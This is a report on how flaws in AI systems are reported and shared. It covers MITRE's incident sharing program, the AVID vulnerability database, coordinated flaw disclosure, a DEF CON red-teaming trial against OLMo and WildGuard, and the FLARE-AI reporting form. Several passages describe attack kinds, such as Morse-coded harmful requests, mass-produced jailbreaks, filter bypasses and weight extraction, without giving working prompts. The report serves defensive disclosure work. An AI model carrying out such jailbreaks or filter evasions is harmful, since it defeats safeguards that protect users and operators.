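Many companies never publish the attacks they suffer, so those attacks never become public case studies. In a November 2023 fact sheet, MITRE described plans for a way to report them confidentially. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research organization whose members are companies and other nongovernmental bodies, released the AI incident sharing program on October 2, 2024. The center's staff compare the program both to the CVE list and to ASIAS, a database through which MITRE helps the aviation industry share safety information. The aviation comparison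 fits better because AI incident reports go to a closed group, while CVE entries are public.

Anyone can submit a report through the program's website. The form asks about the AI components involved, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the attack was detected. Christina Liaghati, who leads ATLAS, told IT Brew (*MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, 2024) that MITRE had deliberately limited the number of required fields, although the form is still the longest that Longpre and colleagues compared. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* includes tampering with a model, feeding it malicious data and cloning someone's voice among its examples of reportable events. MITRE has also invited reports of successful red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, so a reported attack need not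 have caused harm.

MITRE receives each report under a data sharing agreement and keeps it in a protected database. Its staff remove identifying details before passing anything on. According to Longpre and colleagues, the form does not let reporters withhold their identity, so MITRE knows who was attacked even if the other members do not. This arrangement lets staff ask the victim follow-up questions and spares the victim embarrassment in front of competitors. MITRE's public descriptions do not specify whether the shared version keeps the name and version of the AI model, which are the details another user of that model would most need. The reports follow STIX, a standard format for threat information that security software can read, so members could in principle load them directly into their tools.

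Only members of what MITRE calls a trusted community receive the reports. MITRE (2024) says that an organization that submits an incident will be considered for membership, but admission is not guaranteed and there are no published criteria for it. This rule encourages companies to contribute, but a company with no incident to report, perhaps because it is new to AI, has no obvious way to join.

### Who took part, and what came of it

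MITRE named 16 collaborators on the project that built the program:

- Security companies: AttackIQ, BlueRock, Cato Networks, CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer
- Banks: Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Standard Chartered
- Technology, consulting and telecommunications companies: Booz Allen Hamilton, Fujitsu, Intel, Microsoft and Verizon Business
- A hospital operator: HCA Healthcare
- Industry bodies: the Cloud Security Alliance and FS-ISAC, the information sharing center for banks

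These organizations helped design the program but do not necessarily receive its reports, and there appears to be no public list of the recipients. Ten of the 16 stayed on for the next phase of Secure AI, which ended in April 2026. The six newcomers were Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank, Siemens and Sopra Steria.

Microsoft is the only participant in either phase whose chatbot appears in CERT/CC's 2025 note on jailbreaks. The other vendors in the note, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are not listed as participants in either phase. Most participants buy AI models, build them into their own services or sell protection for them. A bank in this group wants to know which attacks other banks have seen and how they stopped them, because it can change its own filters and permissions in response, even though it can't retrain another company's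 model.

There seems to be no published count of the incidents submitted, the alerts sent or the members admitted. In a December 2024 presentation, Liaghati and Baker showed a dashboard for spotting trends across incidents, but it was labeled "notional", and they were still asking organizations to try the submission system. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) listed faster incident sharing as one of the project's four goals for the year. Cunningham and Dotter's account of the completed phase gives totals for new techniques, mitigations and case studies, but not for incidents. They also mention a first "Rapid Response Report", a quicker way to analyze major AI incidents and advise defenders, but MITRE can write such reports from public information rather than submissions.

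Outsiders currently have no evidence that a warning from the program has reached any member in time to stop an attack. The program might still be busy, since members have good reason to keep what they share private, but MITRE could publish the number of incidents shared without identifying anyone.

### Whether MITRE notifies the affected developer

In their comparison of reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues credit ATLAS with "sharing and coordination", which they define as having processes for sharing reports with others, such as affected vendors or governments, and policies for coordinated disclosure. MITRE has a process for sharing reports with members, but its published accounts don't mention staff identifying the developer of an affected model, contacting it, agreeing on an embargo and asking for a fix. CERT/CC's written procedure covers all of these steps. Under MITRE's program,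 a developer may hear about a flaw if it belongs to the community or if someone at MITRE chooses to contact it.

MITRE performs some of the five functions of a shared body. It takes in reports through the sharing program and keeps a public record through ATLAS, though a confidential report may never reach that record. It sends reports to members, who are mostly users of AI, and does not manage embargoes.

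Of the functions its program lacks, MITRE came closest to adding validation. Liaghati and Baker described a plan to connect Dioptra, a National Institute of Standards and Technology platform for testing AI models, to the AI Risk Database, a collection of reports on weaknesses in particular models. A tester would run an attack in Dioptra and send the result to the database, where other users could repeat the experiment. A shared test like this would be very useful for flaws that appear only on some attempts. Sundar included reproducible vulnerability reports in the plan for 2025, but Cunningham and Dotter do not mention them among the results.

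Warning users without involving the developer makes more sense for AI than for most software. If a jailbreak has no complete fix, a hospital that runs a chatbot may gain more from hearing about the attack and restricting what the chatbot can do than from waiting for a better model. This is a reason to have the sharing program alongside a coordinator. But the program doesn't help the thousands of organizations outside its community, which depend on the developer to make the model safer.

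### Funding and control

Federal money pays for MITRE's government research centers, but its Center for Threat-Informed Defense is nonprofit and privately funded. Sixteen member organizations supported the 2024 Secure AI project, so it does not depend directly on a federal contract, although MITRE as a whole depends heavily on the government. The Center publishes its research free of charge. MITRE sells no AI model, so it has no commercial reason to play down a flaw in one developer's product or exaggerate a flaw in another's.

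The companies involved influence what the project covers. According to Colter and colleagues, Intel stressed the value of logging who accesses a model, and Standard Chartered drew attention to people who remove the safety training from open-weight models. Outsiders can also propose additions. The security company Zenity, for example, helped write the techniques on AI agents. Developers of the leading models are less represented than the companies that buy from them, and a project supported mainly by developers might have put more effort into fixing models.

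In February 2026 MITRE (2026) announced an independent advisory council to support the integrity and long-term survival of its ATT&CK catalog. The announcement creates no comparable body for ATLAS. The two catalogs are also starting to overlap. The October 2026 release in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) adds AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK, whose section on company networks already has 227 techniques. Security teams that use only ATT&CK will therefore see more about AI, but MITRE will have to keep the two sets of entries consistent.

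### The six-developer case at MITRE

The university researcher whose jailbreak works on six developers' models could submit it to the incident sharing program. Nobody has used the jailbreak in a real attack yet, but MITRE also invites reports of successful red-teaming exercises, and the jailbreak probably qualifies as one. The researcher would have to give a name, and MITRE would then consider the university for membership.

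If MITRE passed the report on, members running the open-weight model would benefit most. Most people who run the model are anonymous, so a bank in the community might get a private warning here that it would get nowhere else, and could add a filter before the jailbreak became public. The risk is that more people would know a working jailbreak before the developers had responded. Of the six developers, only those in the community could count on hearing about it from MITRE.

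In the public matrix, the finding would probably become another example of LLM Jailbreak, unless it worked in a new way. A seventh developer who read about it would still have to test its own model, and MITRE's code for rehearsing attacks could help. Cunningham and Dotter describe this code, which lets the user choose the model and begins with prompt injection against an organization's chatbot. MITRE planned to release it publicly. A version for this jailbreak would let the seventh developer or CERT/CC's analysts run the same test on many models, and repeat it as often as needed to catch a flaw that doesn't appear every time. MITRE would have to keep that version private until the embargo ended, because attackers could run it too.

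The researcher would do best to report to CERT/CC first and cite the ATLAS number for the technique, so that all six developers can file the report under the same heading. A public case study can follow after the embargo ends. If the researcher also wants to warn MITRE's members before then, the data sharing agreement can specify who may see the prompt and when.

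## The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID)

Volunteers run the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a free public catalog of the ways AI systems fail. Its entries concern particular models and products, often with test results, whereas MITRE ATLAS describes methods of attack. Unlike CERT/CC's form, AVID also accepts failures that involve no attacker, such as gender bias in a language model. Like MITRE, it has no published procedure for telling a developer about a flaw.

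### Origins and scope

Subho Majumdar, a machine learning scientist, and a few collaborators built the first version of AVID over the 2022 holidays and put it online in January 2023. According to AVID's *2023 in review*, its parent organization, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), became a recognized US nonprofit that April. ARVA's founding directors include Nathan Butters, a product manager at Salesforce, and Brian Pendleton, an AI security researcher. Rumman Chowdhury and Kush Varshney, both prominent in responsible AI, sat on its board.

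AVID's founders wanted to connect the National Vulnerability Database, the case studies in MITRE ATLAS, and the AI Incident Database, which records harms reported in the news. AVID's *Introduction* adds unintentional failures to these. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* therefore counts a biased dataset as a vulnerability, even if nobody could exploit it. AVID uses "vulnerability" about as broadly as others use "flaw".

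In early 2026 AVID narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI, which includes chatbots, the models behind them, AI agents and the tools for building them. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that many serious failures now happen in whole systems rather than in models alone. For example, a prompt injection in GPT Academic, an open-source tool, let an attacker run code. AVID kept its older entries and labeled them legacy.

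### Reports, vulnerabilities and the taxonomy

AVID has two kinds of entry. A report documents one occurrence of a failure, with evidence. A vulnerability entry describes a recurring failure and can bring together several reports. AVID compares vulnerability entries to CVE numbers.

Each entry has an identifier such as AVID-2023-V005, which marks the fifth vulnerability entry of 2023. Reports have an R in place of the V. The year is when AVID cataloged the entry, which can be later than the year the flaw was discovered. For example, AVID-2026-R0435 describes a weakness in a Microsoft content filter and has a reporting date of March 2024.

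AVID's *Database* sorts reports into four types by the strength of their numerical evidence:

- Issue: a description based on one sample or a handful
- Advisory: a description based on several incidents
- Measurement: a test with data and a metric
- Detection: a measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical

These types suit flaws that appear only on some attempts. A jailbreak that someone saw work once would count as an issue, and one that worked on 30 of 600 attempts would count as a measurement.

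The AVID taxonomy classifies each failure in two ways. The effect view, intended for auditors, has three domains: Security, Ethics and Performance. A jailbreak belongs under Security, gender bias under Ethics, and a chatbot's made-up references under Performance. The lifecycle view, intended for developers, follows the steps of building an AI system and can help them decide when to check for a failure. Majumdar's *Introducing AVID v0.1* traces this view to CRISP-DM, a standard process for data projects that runs from understanding the business problem to deployment.

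AVID originally mapped every entry to this taxonomy. Since 2026, organizations have also been able to apply ATLAS techniques, CVSS (the usual severity score for software flaws) or their own categories to the same entries.

### One entry, field by field

AVID's first report, AVID-2022-R0001, is about gender bias in bert-base-uncased, a small open language model from Google. The table describes that report using the main fields from AVID's *auxiliary classes*, which are part of its technical documentation.

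| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| description | A summary: gender bias when the model completes sentences |
| problemtype | The class (an evaluation of a language model), the type (Detection) and details of the problem |
| affects | The developer, the deployer, and the name and kind of artifact (bert-base-uncased, a model) |
| metrics | The HONEST score, which measures how often a model completes sentences with hurtful words, and the test that decides whether the score is too high |
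| references | Supporting articles, code or screenshots |
| impact | The place in the taxonomy, here under Ethics |
| credit | Whoever found the problem |

AVID-2022-V001 is the vulnerability entry for this bias. AVID's documentation lists R0001 and R0002 as the entry's two reports, but in the public list R0002 covers a different model, xlm-roberta-base, and the other report on bert-base-uncased is R0003. The error is minor, but readers rely on these links to see which findings belong together.

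None of the main fields records whether anyone told the developer, what it replied or whether it changed the model.

### From submission to publication

Anyone can fill in AVID's web form or propose an entry through GitHub, where AVID keeps its files. Longpre and colleagues count 13 to 19 fields on the form, of which only six are required, but Majumdar reports that almost all early submitters found the form a burden. AVID now offers a tool that uses an AI agent to collect the details and draft a report from a single web address. This saves the submitter time, but someone still has to check the draft.

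Under the original procedure, AVID's team reviewed each report and attached it, with credit, to a new or existing vulnerability entry. AVID's introduction describes the entries as "vetted and curated" without explaining who decides, on what criteria, or whether reviewers rerun the tests.

In June 2023, ARVA told a US government agency that a database of AI vulnerabilities needs a robust way to settle disputes and that its editors should be accountable to outsiders, according to Anderson's summary in *ARVA Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*.

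In 2026 AVID stopped creating vulnerability entries and now keeps every submission as a report. Majumdar says this is because the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) also finds that clear standards are needed for classifying AI weaknesses. The pause is understandable, but vulnerability entries were the part of AVID best suited to transferable flaws, because an entry could give reports of the same jailbreak on six models a common number.

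### What the database contains

As of March 2026, AVID listed 740 reports and 40 vulnerability entries. The latest report was dated March 17.

| Year in identifier | Issue | Advisory | Measurement | Detection | All reports | Vulnerability entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| 2023 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 27 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 0 | 2 | 23 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
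| 2026 | 14 | 121 | 572 | 0 | 707 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 125 | 595 | 5 | 740 | 40 |

Before the relaunch the database was tiny. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only ten reports and took the two from 2025 as a sign that the project was still active. Nearly all the growth since then comes from automated tools and other people's catalogs. Judging by their titles and Majumdar's list of sources, the 707 reports from 2026 break down as follows:

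- 511 results from garak, an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses
- 92 CVE records, including 34 for the AI agent OpenClaw
- 66 jailbreaks and prompt injections, apparently from 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI
- 31 flaws in particular products, apparently from the companies Wiz, Mindgard and The Browser Company
- 7 results from Inspect AI, a framework for testing models

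Garak runs many separate tests, called probes, and AVID files one report per probe. One probe hides a harmful request in Morse code, and another checks whether the model invents software packages that don't exist. A full scan of one model therefore produces 88 reports. The 511 garak reports cover only six models, all open-weight. Each report records that someone ran a test, which doesn't mean the test found a flaw, and AVID has classified none of them as detections. The database must therefore contain far fewer than 740 distinct flaws.

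The scans are still useful for studying transferable flaws. AVID has results for the same 71 probes on models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Mistral, so a researcher can look for attacks that work on several models. The jailbreak reports are more directly relevant, since 52 of the 66 titles refer to multiple models.

Only five reports appear to have been submitted by individuals, three in 2023 and two in 2025. One is a complaint that ChatGPT links the wrong authors to papers. Most of the 40 vulnerability entries also appear to be copies, about 16 from ATLAS and 18 from the AI Incident Database. For example, AVID-2023-V005, on a hijacked camera used to fool a facial recognition system, probably describes the Shanghai tax fraud that MITRE had already cataloged.

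The AI Incident Database uses the same two layers, grouping several reports under one incident, but it starts from harm that has already happened. For example, it includes the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, while AVID can list a biased model before it harms anyone. AVID also aims to give enough detail for others to repeat a test on a specific model, which news articles rarely do, but someone has to run the test first. By September 2024, the AI Incident Database held 759 incidents and more than 3,500 reports, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), when AVID had about 40 vulnerabilities.

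### Use in other software

Several outside tools connect to AVID's format or taxonomy. garak has been linked to AVID since July 2023. garak's *Reporting hits* encourages users to send their findings to AVID, and garak's *report (AVID)* gives a command that converts a scan into AVID's format. Giskard, another testing tool, connects its scan results to the AVID taxonomy, according to Giskard's *AVID*. AVID built a similar connection to Inspect AI and contributed two tests for social bias to Inspect AI's collection.

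Security teams can also get AVID entries through at least one other service. VulnCheck, a company that supplies vulnerability data, includes AVID in its *Vulnerability Databases*, alongside a catalog of flaws in cloud services. VulnCheck's customers could therefore find an AVID report without having heard of AVID.

AVID's adopters are people who make testing and security tools. There appears to be no published case of a developer changing a model because of an AVID entry, and no published figure for how many people consult the database.

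### Volunteers, grants and partners

AVID describes its first year as a grassroots effort with "no deep pockets backing us". In May 2023 it won a Magic Grant from the Brown Institute for Media Innovation. The Brown Institute's *AVID* says the project proposed to work with the communities involved to design, among other things, an editorial process, a taxonomy and a governance structure. It does not give the size of the grant. Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues write in *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections* that the grant supported their time on a campaign for legal protection of good-faith testers. The Omidyar Network funded ARVA's joint research on red-teaming with the institute Data & Society. ARVA also takes donations through Open Collective, where it publishes contributions.

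Work on the project has been uneven. AVID issued no identifiers for 2024, and piwheels lists no new version of AVID's software package, *avidtools*, between March 2024 and June 2025. After the relaunch, Majumdar promised a release every one or two weeks. Automatic data imports make that pace more realistic for volunteers, but people are still needed to review hundreds of reports properly.

None of AVID's known funders develops leading models, which gives it some independence, but its leaders do work in the industry. Majumdar co-founded Vijil, an AI software company. AVID nevertheless lists a way around Vijil's own prompt injection filter (AVID-2026-R0432), which is some evidence of neutrality but not proof.

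ARVA also has contacts that a notification service would need. NIST (2024) lists it among the first members of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, along with Anthropic, Amazon and Apple, but membership didn't create a channel for sending these companies flaw reports.

### The argument for an open catalog

ARVA bases its argument on the success of CVE and the NVD. Standard descriptions in a public database let security teams learn from each other's findings, and in ARVA's 2023 comments, Anderson and the other contributors wanted the same for AI. They stressed failures that attackers don't cause, such as discrimination and unreliability, because the people affected may otherwise have no way to learn about them. According to AVID's documentation, developers could also check a model's known problems before building on it, and regulators could see which organizations cause the most harm.

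One objection to AVID is that listing a flaw doesn't get it fixed unless the report also reaches the developer. A developer that never checks AVID won't learn of the flaw there, while an attacker may well check it. CVE works partly because many flaws are disclosed privately before they are listed, a step AVID has not copied.

In its comments, ARVA favored telling the company before the public if there was evidence that the company would take the report seriously and mitigate the flaw. Otherwise, a body that weighs the ethical issues would decide whether to publish without warning the company. AVID has not described such a body in operation, and Longpre and colleagues found no process for sharing its reports with affected vendors. Majumdar wants AVID's software to pass information to development teams around the world, but each team has to choose to use the software.

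The objection is strongest for hosted models, which only their developers can change. It is weaker for open-weight models, because a business that runs its own copy can act on a public entry itself. It hardly applies to a biased model whose developer has known of the problem for years and not fixed it. But AVID is useful for a new jailbreak on hosted models only after someone else has warned the developers.

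### The six-developer case in AVID

The university researcher whose jailbreak works on six developers' models should therefore report it to AVID last. Publishing an entry would break any embargo still in force. Even proposing the entry on GitHub could break the embargo, because others can read a proposed change before AVID accepts it.

Once CERT/CC had published its note, AVID would be a good place for the details that the 2025 note lacked. In a report that would count as a measurement, the researcher could list all six models in the affects field, with their versions in the names, and give each model's success rate under metrics. A reader could then compare the models and repeat the test later to see whether a developer had improved its model.

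A business choosing between open-weight models could find the report and test the one it wanted to use. The seventh developer could find it too, but nobody at AVID would be responsible for alerting that company. If another researcher later showed that the jailbreak worked on the seventh model, AVID would file a second report. Until AVID resumes its vulnerability entries, the two reports would have separate numbers, and the second researcher would have to cite the first report to show the connection.

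## Coordinated flaw disclosure and the FLARE-AI reporting system

CERT/CC, MITRE and AVID all adapted institutions that software security already had. Since 2024, a loose group of AI researchers and hackers has worked instead on what someone who finds an AI flaw should write in a report and how that report can reach everyone concerned. They published a proposal, tried it out at a hacker conference, and in July 2026 launched FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), a web form for sending one report to many organizations. All three efforts involved Avijit Ghosh, a researcher at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models.

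### The 2024 proposal

A problem counts as a vulnerability on the CVE list only if someone can exploit it to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) that this definition leaves out much of what goes wrong with AI. A model can give biased answers without harming any of the three, and even attacks on models fit the definition badly. In 2019, for example, CERT/CC published a note on a way to get malicious files past Cylance's AI-based antivirus software, but the flaw never received a CVE number.

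The proposal for coordinated flaw disclosure would keep the procedure of coordinated disclosure but widen what it covers. A flaw would be any unexpected behavior outside the model's intent and scope, as stated by the developer in an extended model card, a public document about what the model is for and how well it works. The intent section gives the model's purpose and, where possible, measurable targets. The scope section lists known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within the next year.

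One of their examples is a program that detects malicious software. Its developer might promise in the program's card that it will miss no more than 10% of malicious files for any customer with more than 100 devices. A single missed file would then be an error of the kind expected from machine learning. But if the program missed 30% of malicious files at a company with 200 devices, the company would have a flaw to report.

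A report would go through up to four steps:

1. The reporter submits sample inputs, together with the outputs the model should not have given, and explains how they violate the model card.
2. The developer checks whether the samples support the claim.
3. The developer decides whether the problem is within scope and violates the stated intent. It can also reject the report because the samples are unrepresentative.
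4. If the developer rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators.

The panel is the biggest departure from software practice, where a reporter whose claim the vendor rejects can usually only go public. It would help most with hosted models, because the developer may be the only one with enough data to settle the dispute. The adjudicators could examine that data in confidence and either uphold the rejection or recognize the flaw, in which case the developer would have to start working on it. Cattell and his coauthors expected few appeals and suggested that the outside experts who audit AI systems could also hear them.

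They also wanted software to check reports automatically. The developer would keep the samples from each accepted report and rerun them on later versions, since a flaw can return after retraining. The same samples could be run on a competitor's model to see whether it has the same flaw, though the proposal does not include this.

The weak point of coordinated flaw disclosure is that developers write their own model cards, so a developer that promises very little has very few reportable flaws. Cattell and colleagues noticed that Meta's card for Llama 2 was extensive, while Mistral's card for its first model was too sparse for their process. Their remedy is a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people have adopted it, whatever the card says. But they did not set the threshold, and only the developer of a hosted chatbot knows how many people use it for a given purpose.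 Longpre and colleagues later avoided part of this problem in FLARE-AI by also counting violations of implicit policies as flaws.

### The trial at DEF CON

The group tested the proposal in August 2024 at DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the two-day event, Generative Red Team 2. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a model that screens for harmful requests and answers. The organizers wrote a deliberately overambitious model card and challenged participants to prove it wrong. The 495 participants filed 200 reports and received $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

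McGregor and colleagues do not say how many reports the judges accepted, but the payments allow a rough estimate. One participant received a $1,000 bonus, which leaves $6,400 for the standard awards of $50 and $500. If there were no other kinds of award, the judges paid for at least 20 reports (twelve at $500 and eight at $50) and at most 110, because one participant won two of the $500 awards. The share of reports that were paid is therefore between 10% and 55%.

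The judges reviewed 200 reports in two days, which was much like peer-reviewing small scientific papers. They sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the reporter had shown another example of a known kind of failure instead of a systematic flaw. Security researchers are used to proving a vulnerability with one working exploit, but because everyone expects a model to fail sometimes, the judges wanted evidence that it failed regularly across a whole class of requests.

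The organizers changed the rules during the event. To keep participants from giving up, they added a $50 award for an interesting single prompt and kept the $500 award for systematic failures. Participants then discovered that they could mass-produce single jailbreaks, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying for them. One security engineer was frustrated at first because the judges would not accept single prompts as sufficient evidence. The $50 award helped him, but single jailbreaks soon stopped qualifying for it, which frustrated him again. He kept talking to the judges and learned to test jailbreaks systematically. He earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid out. His case suggests that outsiders can learn to write good reports, but it took many conversations with the judges.

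Other problems came from the setup. The organizers had planned the event in three months and joined four separate pieces of software. While reading the reports, the judges discovered that WildGuard was more permissive than they had expected. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. Many of the reported jailbreaks therefore reflected how the two models were connected. Participants could not see this, and neither could a customer of a commercial chatbot, so a reporter may blame the wrong component in good faith.

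The best-documented fix was a change to the model card. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false, although the card implied that the model was suitable for this. The developers added a statement that it was not suitable. McGregor and colleagues expect this to make harm much less likely among responsible users, but people who ask a chatbot for legal advice seldom read its model card. Under the 2024 definition, a developer can remove a flaw by claiming less for the model, without changing the model itself. McGregor and colleagues also expect the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the jailbreak reports, but they had no retest results at the time.

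The trial's system recorded every prompt and answer, a feature worth copying because it kept participants from reporting only the failures. Spot checks did find several reports whose claims didn't match their own data.

The trial left the independent panel largely untested. Longpre and colleagues later wrote that such a panel had mediated disputes at the event, but McGregor and colleagues report that the judges came from the Allen Institute for AI and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes. Volunteers helped participants make their case, but McGregor and colleagues mention no separate body that could overrule the judges. Only one developer took part, so nobody had to pass a report from one company to another.

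### Tags and subscribers

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a 2025 post from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), proposed that outside testers use a checklist, that developers protect and reward them, and that a Disclosure Coordination Center route standardized reports to everyone affected.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), by AVID's Majumdar and Pendleton with Gupta, summarizes how such routing could work. Each report would carry tags, and organizations would subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta, for example, could subscribe to "Llama 3.3" and receive every report about that model. This would save the reporter from having to find the right address at Meta and the center from having to decide case by case whom to tell.

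The method takes little effort and scales well, since a developer subscribes only once and a business that runs someone else's model could do the same. But it only works if the reporter attaches the right tags. Someone who has tested a jailbreak on Llama 3.3 will tag Llama 3.3, so another developer whose model has the same flaw will not hear of it unless that developer subscribes to competitors' tags. Companies also retrain open-weight models and release them under new names, which a search for the original name would miss.

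Subscribing to a kind of attack, such as all jailbreaks, would close these gaps, but it would also give each subscriber a supply of working attacks on its rivals' products. Any center that used tags would therefore have to decide who may subscribe to what. This is especially difficult for open-weight models, because anyone can truthfully claim to be running one.

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* described the team's plans for a prototype website and its talks with partners about piloting the center. The website became FLARE-AI, but the center does not appear to have opened, which would leave the software for distributing reports without staff to support it.

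### What the survey of reporting forms found

Before building their own form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. The table gives their main findings, with FLARE-AI in the last row. "Coordinates" means the organization has a process for sharing reports with others and a policy on coordinated disclosure.

| Reporting system | Accepts reports on | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Coordinates | Public disclosure |
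|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (AI bug bounty) | Own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (content reports) | Own systems | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Own systems | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes | No |
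| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No | Yes | No |
| AVID | Any | 6 | 13–19 | No | No | Yes |
| 0DIN (Mozilla) | Any | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC | Any | 9 | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| OECD | Any | 7 | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | Yes | No |

HackerOne and Bugcrowd are companies that handle bug reports for others, and AIAAIC is a public collection of AI incidents and controversies. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, has a reporting framework that some governments use internally, but the framework has no public form.

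Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, while nine have a route to public disclosure and eight coordinate with others. But three of those eight are developers' own forms, where coordination is mostly between the reporter and the developer, so a report of a jailbreak that affects several developers' models may not reach the others.

The reporting systems also differ in which problems they accept. Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty program, and it sends problems with harmful content to separate channels. OpenAI has two reporting forms, and the same problem may fit both. A researcher who wants to report one jailbreak to several companies has to work out each company's categories first.

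Almost all reporting forms omit some useful questions. People who receive reports said they urgently need to know whether the flaw is already public or about to be, because this determines how fast they must act, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms include a question about it.

### Who helped design FLARE-AI

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues showed early versions of their form to 49 experts from 32 organizations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and four came from the established coordinators CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE. The rest included people from incident databases, bug bounty companies, and safety and policy groups.

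The developers that Longpre and colleagues consulted were Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Four of the eight chatbots in CERT/CC's 2025 jailbreak note belong to companies not on this list (DeepSeek, Microsoft, Mistral and X). Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they spoke mainly to organizations in North America and Europe. A form that suits those developers may not suit a Chinese one.

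Security researchers warned that too many required fields would discourage people from reporting, while developers asked for more detail so that they could reproduce a flaw and send it to the right team. As a compromise, the FLARE-AI form has a short set of required fields and longer optional sections that appear only when relevant.

The consultation also led to many smaller changes. Academics pointed out that flattery by a chatbot may do little harm to any one person but a lot across millions, so the form rates severity separately for individuals and for society. "Policy violations" became "potential policy violations" because the original wording sounded as if the reporter was admitting to something. Developers wanted to know the reporter's country, which can affect developers' duties under European law. Reporters who don't know which model a product uses can now select "unknown".

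### How the form works

The form has eight steps. The first consists of three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the form stops and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. Possessing or sending such material, even as evidence, may be a crime. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on this.

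The other two answers determine the type of report, and with it the questions that follow:

| | Could be used with bad intent | Could not |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm has occurred** | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| **No harm yet** | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The reporter doesn't need to know the difference between a hazard and a vulnerability. They then describe the affected systems, the kind of harm, who suffers it, how to reproduce the flaw and what evidence exists. Once the reporter selects a product, the form displays the developer's usage policies, which makes it easier to identify which rule the model broke. Contact details are optional.

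The result is a file in JSON-LD, a text format that labels each piece of information so that software can interpret it. Other programs can convert the file into the formats that AVID, CERT/CC, CISA and the CVE list use. CISA's format lets a company mark a flaw as under investigation, which would have suited the six companies that CERT/CC's file could not list in 2025.

In the last step, the form suggests recipients. If the report tags a particular model, the list automatically includes its developer, along with coordinators and databases that handle that type of flaw. The reporter can change the selection, then send the report to all the selected recipients or just download it. Longpre and colleagues developed the form with CERT/CC, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They write that several of these partners have committed to receiving reports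 this way, which does not mean that they already do.

A sample report in the paper shows why accurate tags matter. It describes an attack in which researchers recovered part of the weights of OpenAI models by sending ordinary queries. The description lists ada and babbage as the models from which they extracted complete sections, but the only model tagged is GPT-3.5-Turbo. The report would still reach the right company because all three models are OpenAI's. If a report about six companies had the same tagging error, some of them would not be informed.

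### From 51 required fields to 6

The survey can be used to estimate how much work FLARE-AI saves. Suppose a researcher wants to report a jailbreak to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ask CERT/CC to coordinate, and add the finding to the ATLAS program and AVID. The separate forms have 51 required fields in total: 5 for Anthropic, 8 for Google (the lower figure), 4 for OpenAI (on its Bugcrowd form), 13 for CERT/CC, 15 for ATLAS and 6 for AVID. FLARE-AI requires 6, although Longpre and colleagues elsewhere put its core at 6 to 8.

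This comparison somewhat overstates FLARE-AI's advantage. Many of the 51 fields overlap, so the researcher could copy and paste many of the answers. A report with only six completed fields would also lack details that the recipients consider essential. CERT/CC, for example, requires 13 fields, and converting a file into its format can't supply information that the reporter never entered. Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will have to write back with questions.

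A fairer comparison is between complete reports, which require 115 to 140 answers across the six existing forms and 17 to 30 on FLARE-AI. FLARE-AI still requires about five to seven times fewer answers, and the advantage grows with each additional developer. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. A volunteer who has already spent a weekend finding a jailbreak may well stop after the first form.

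### What happens after the report is sent

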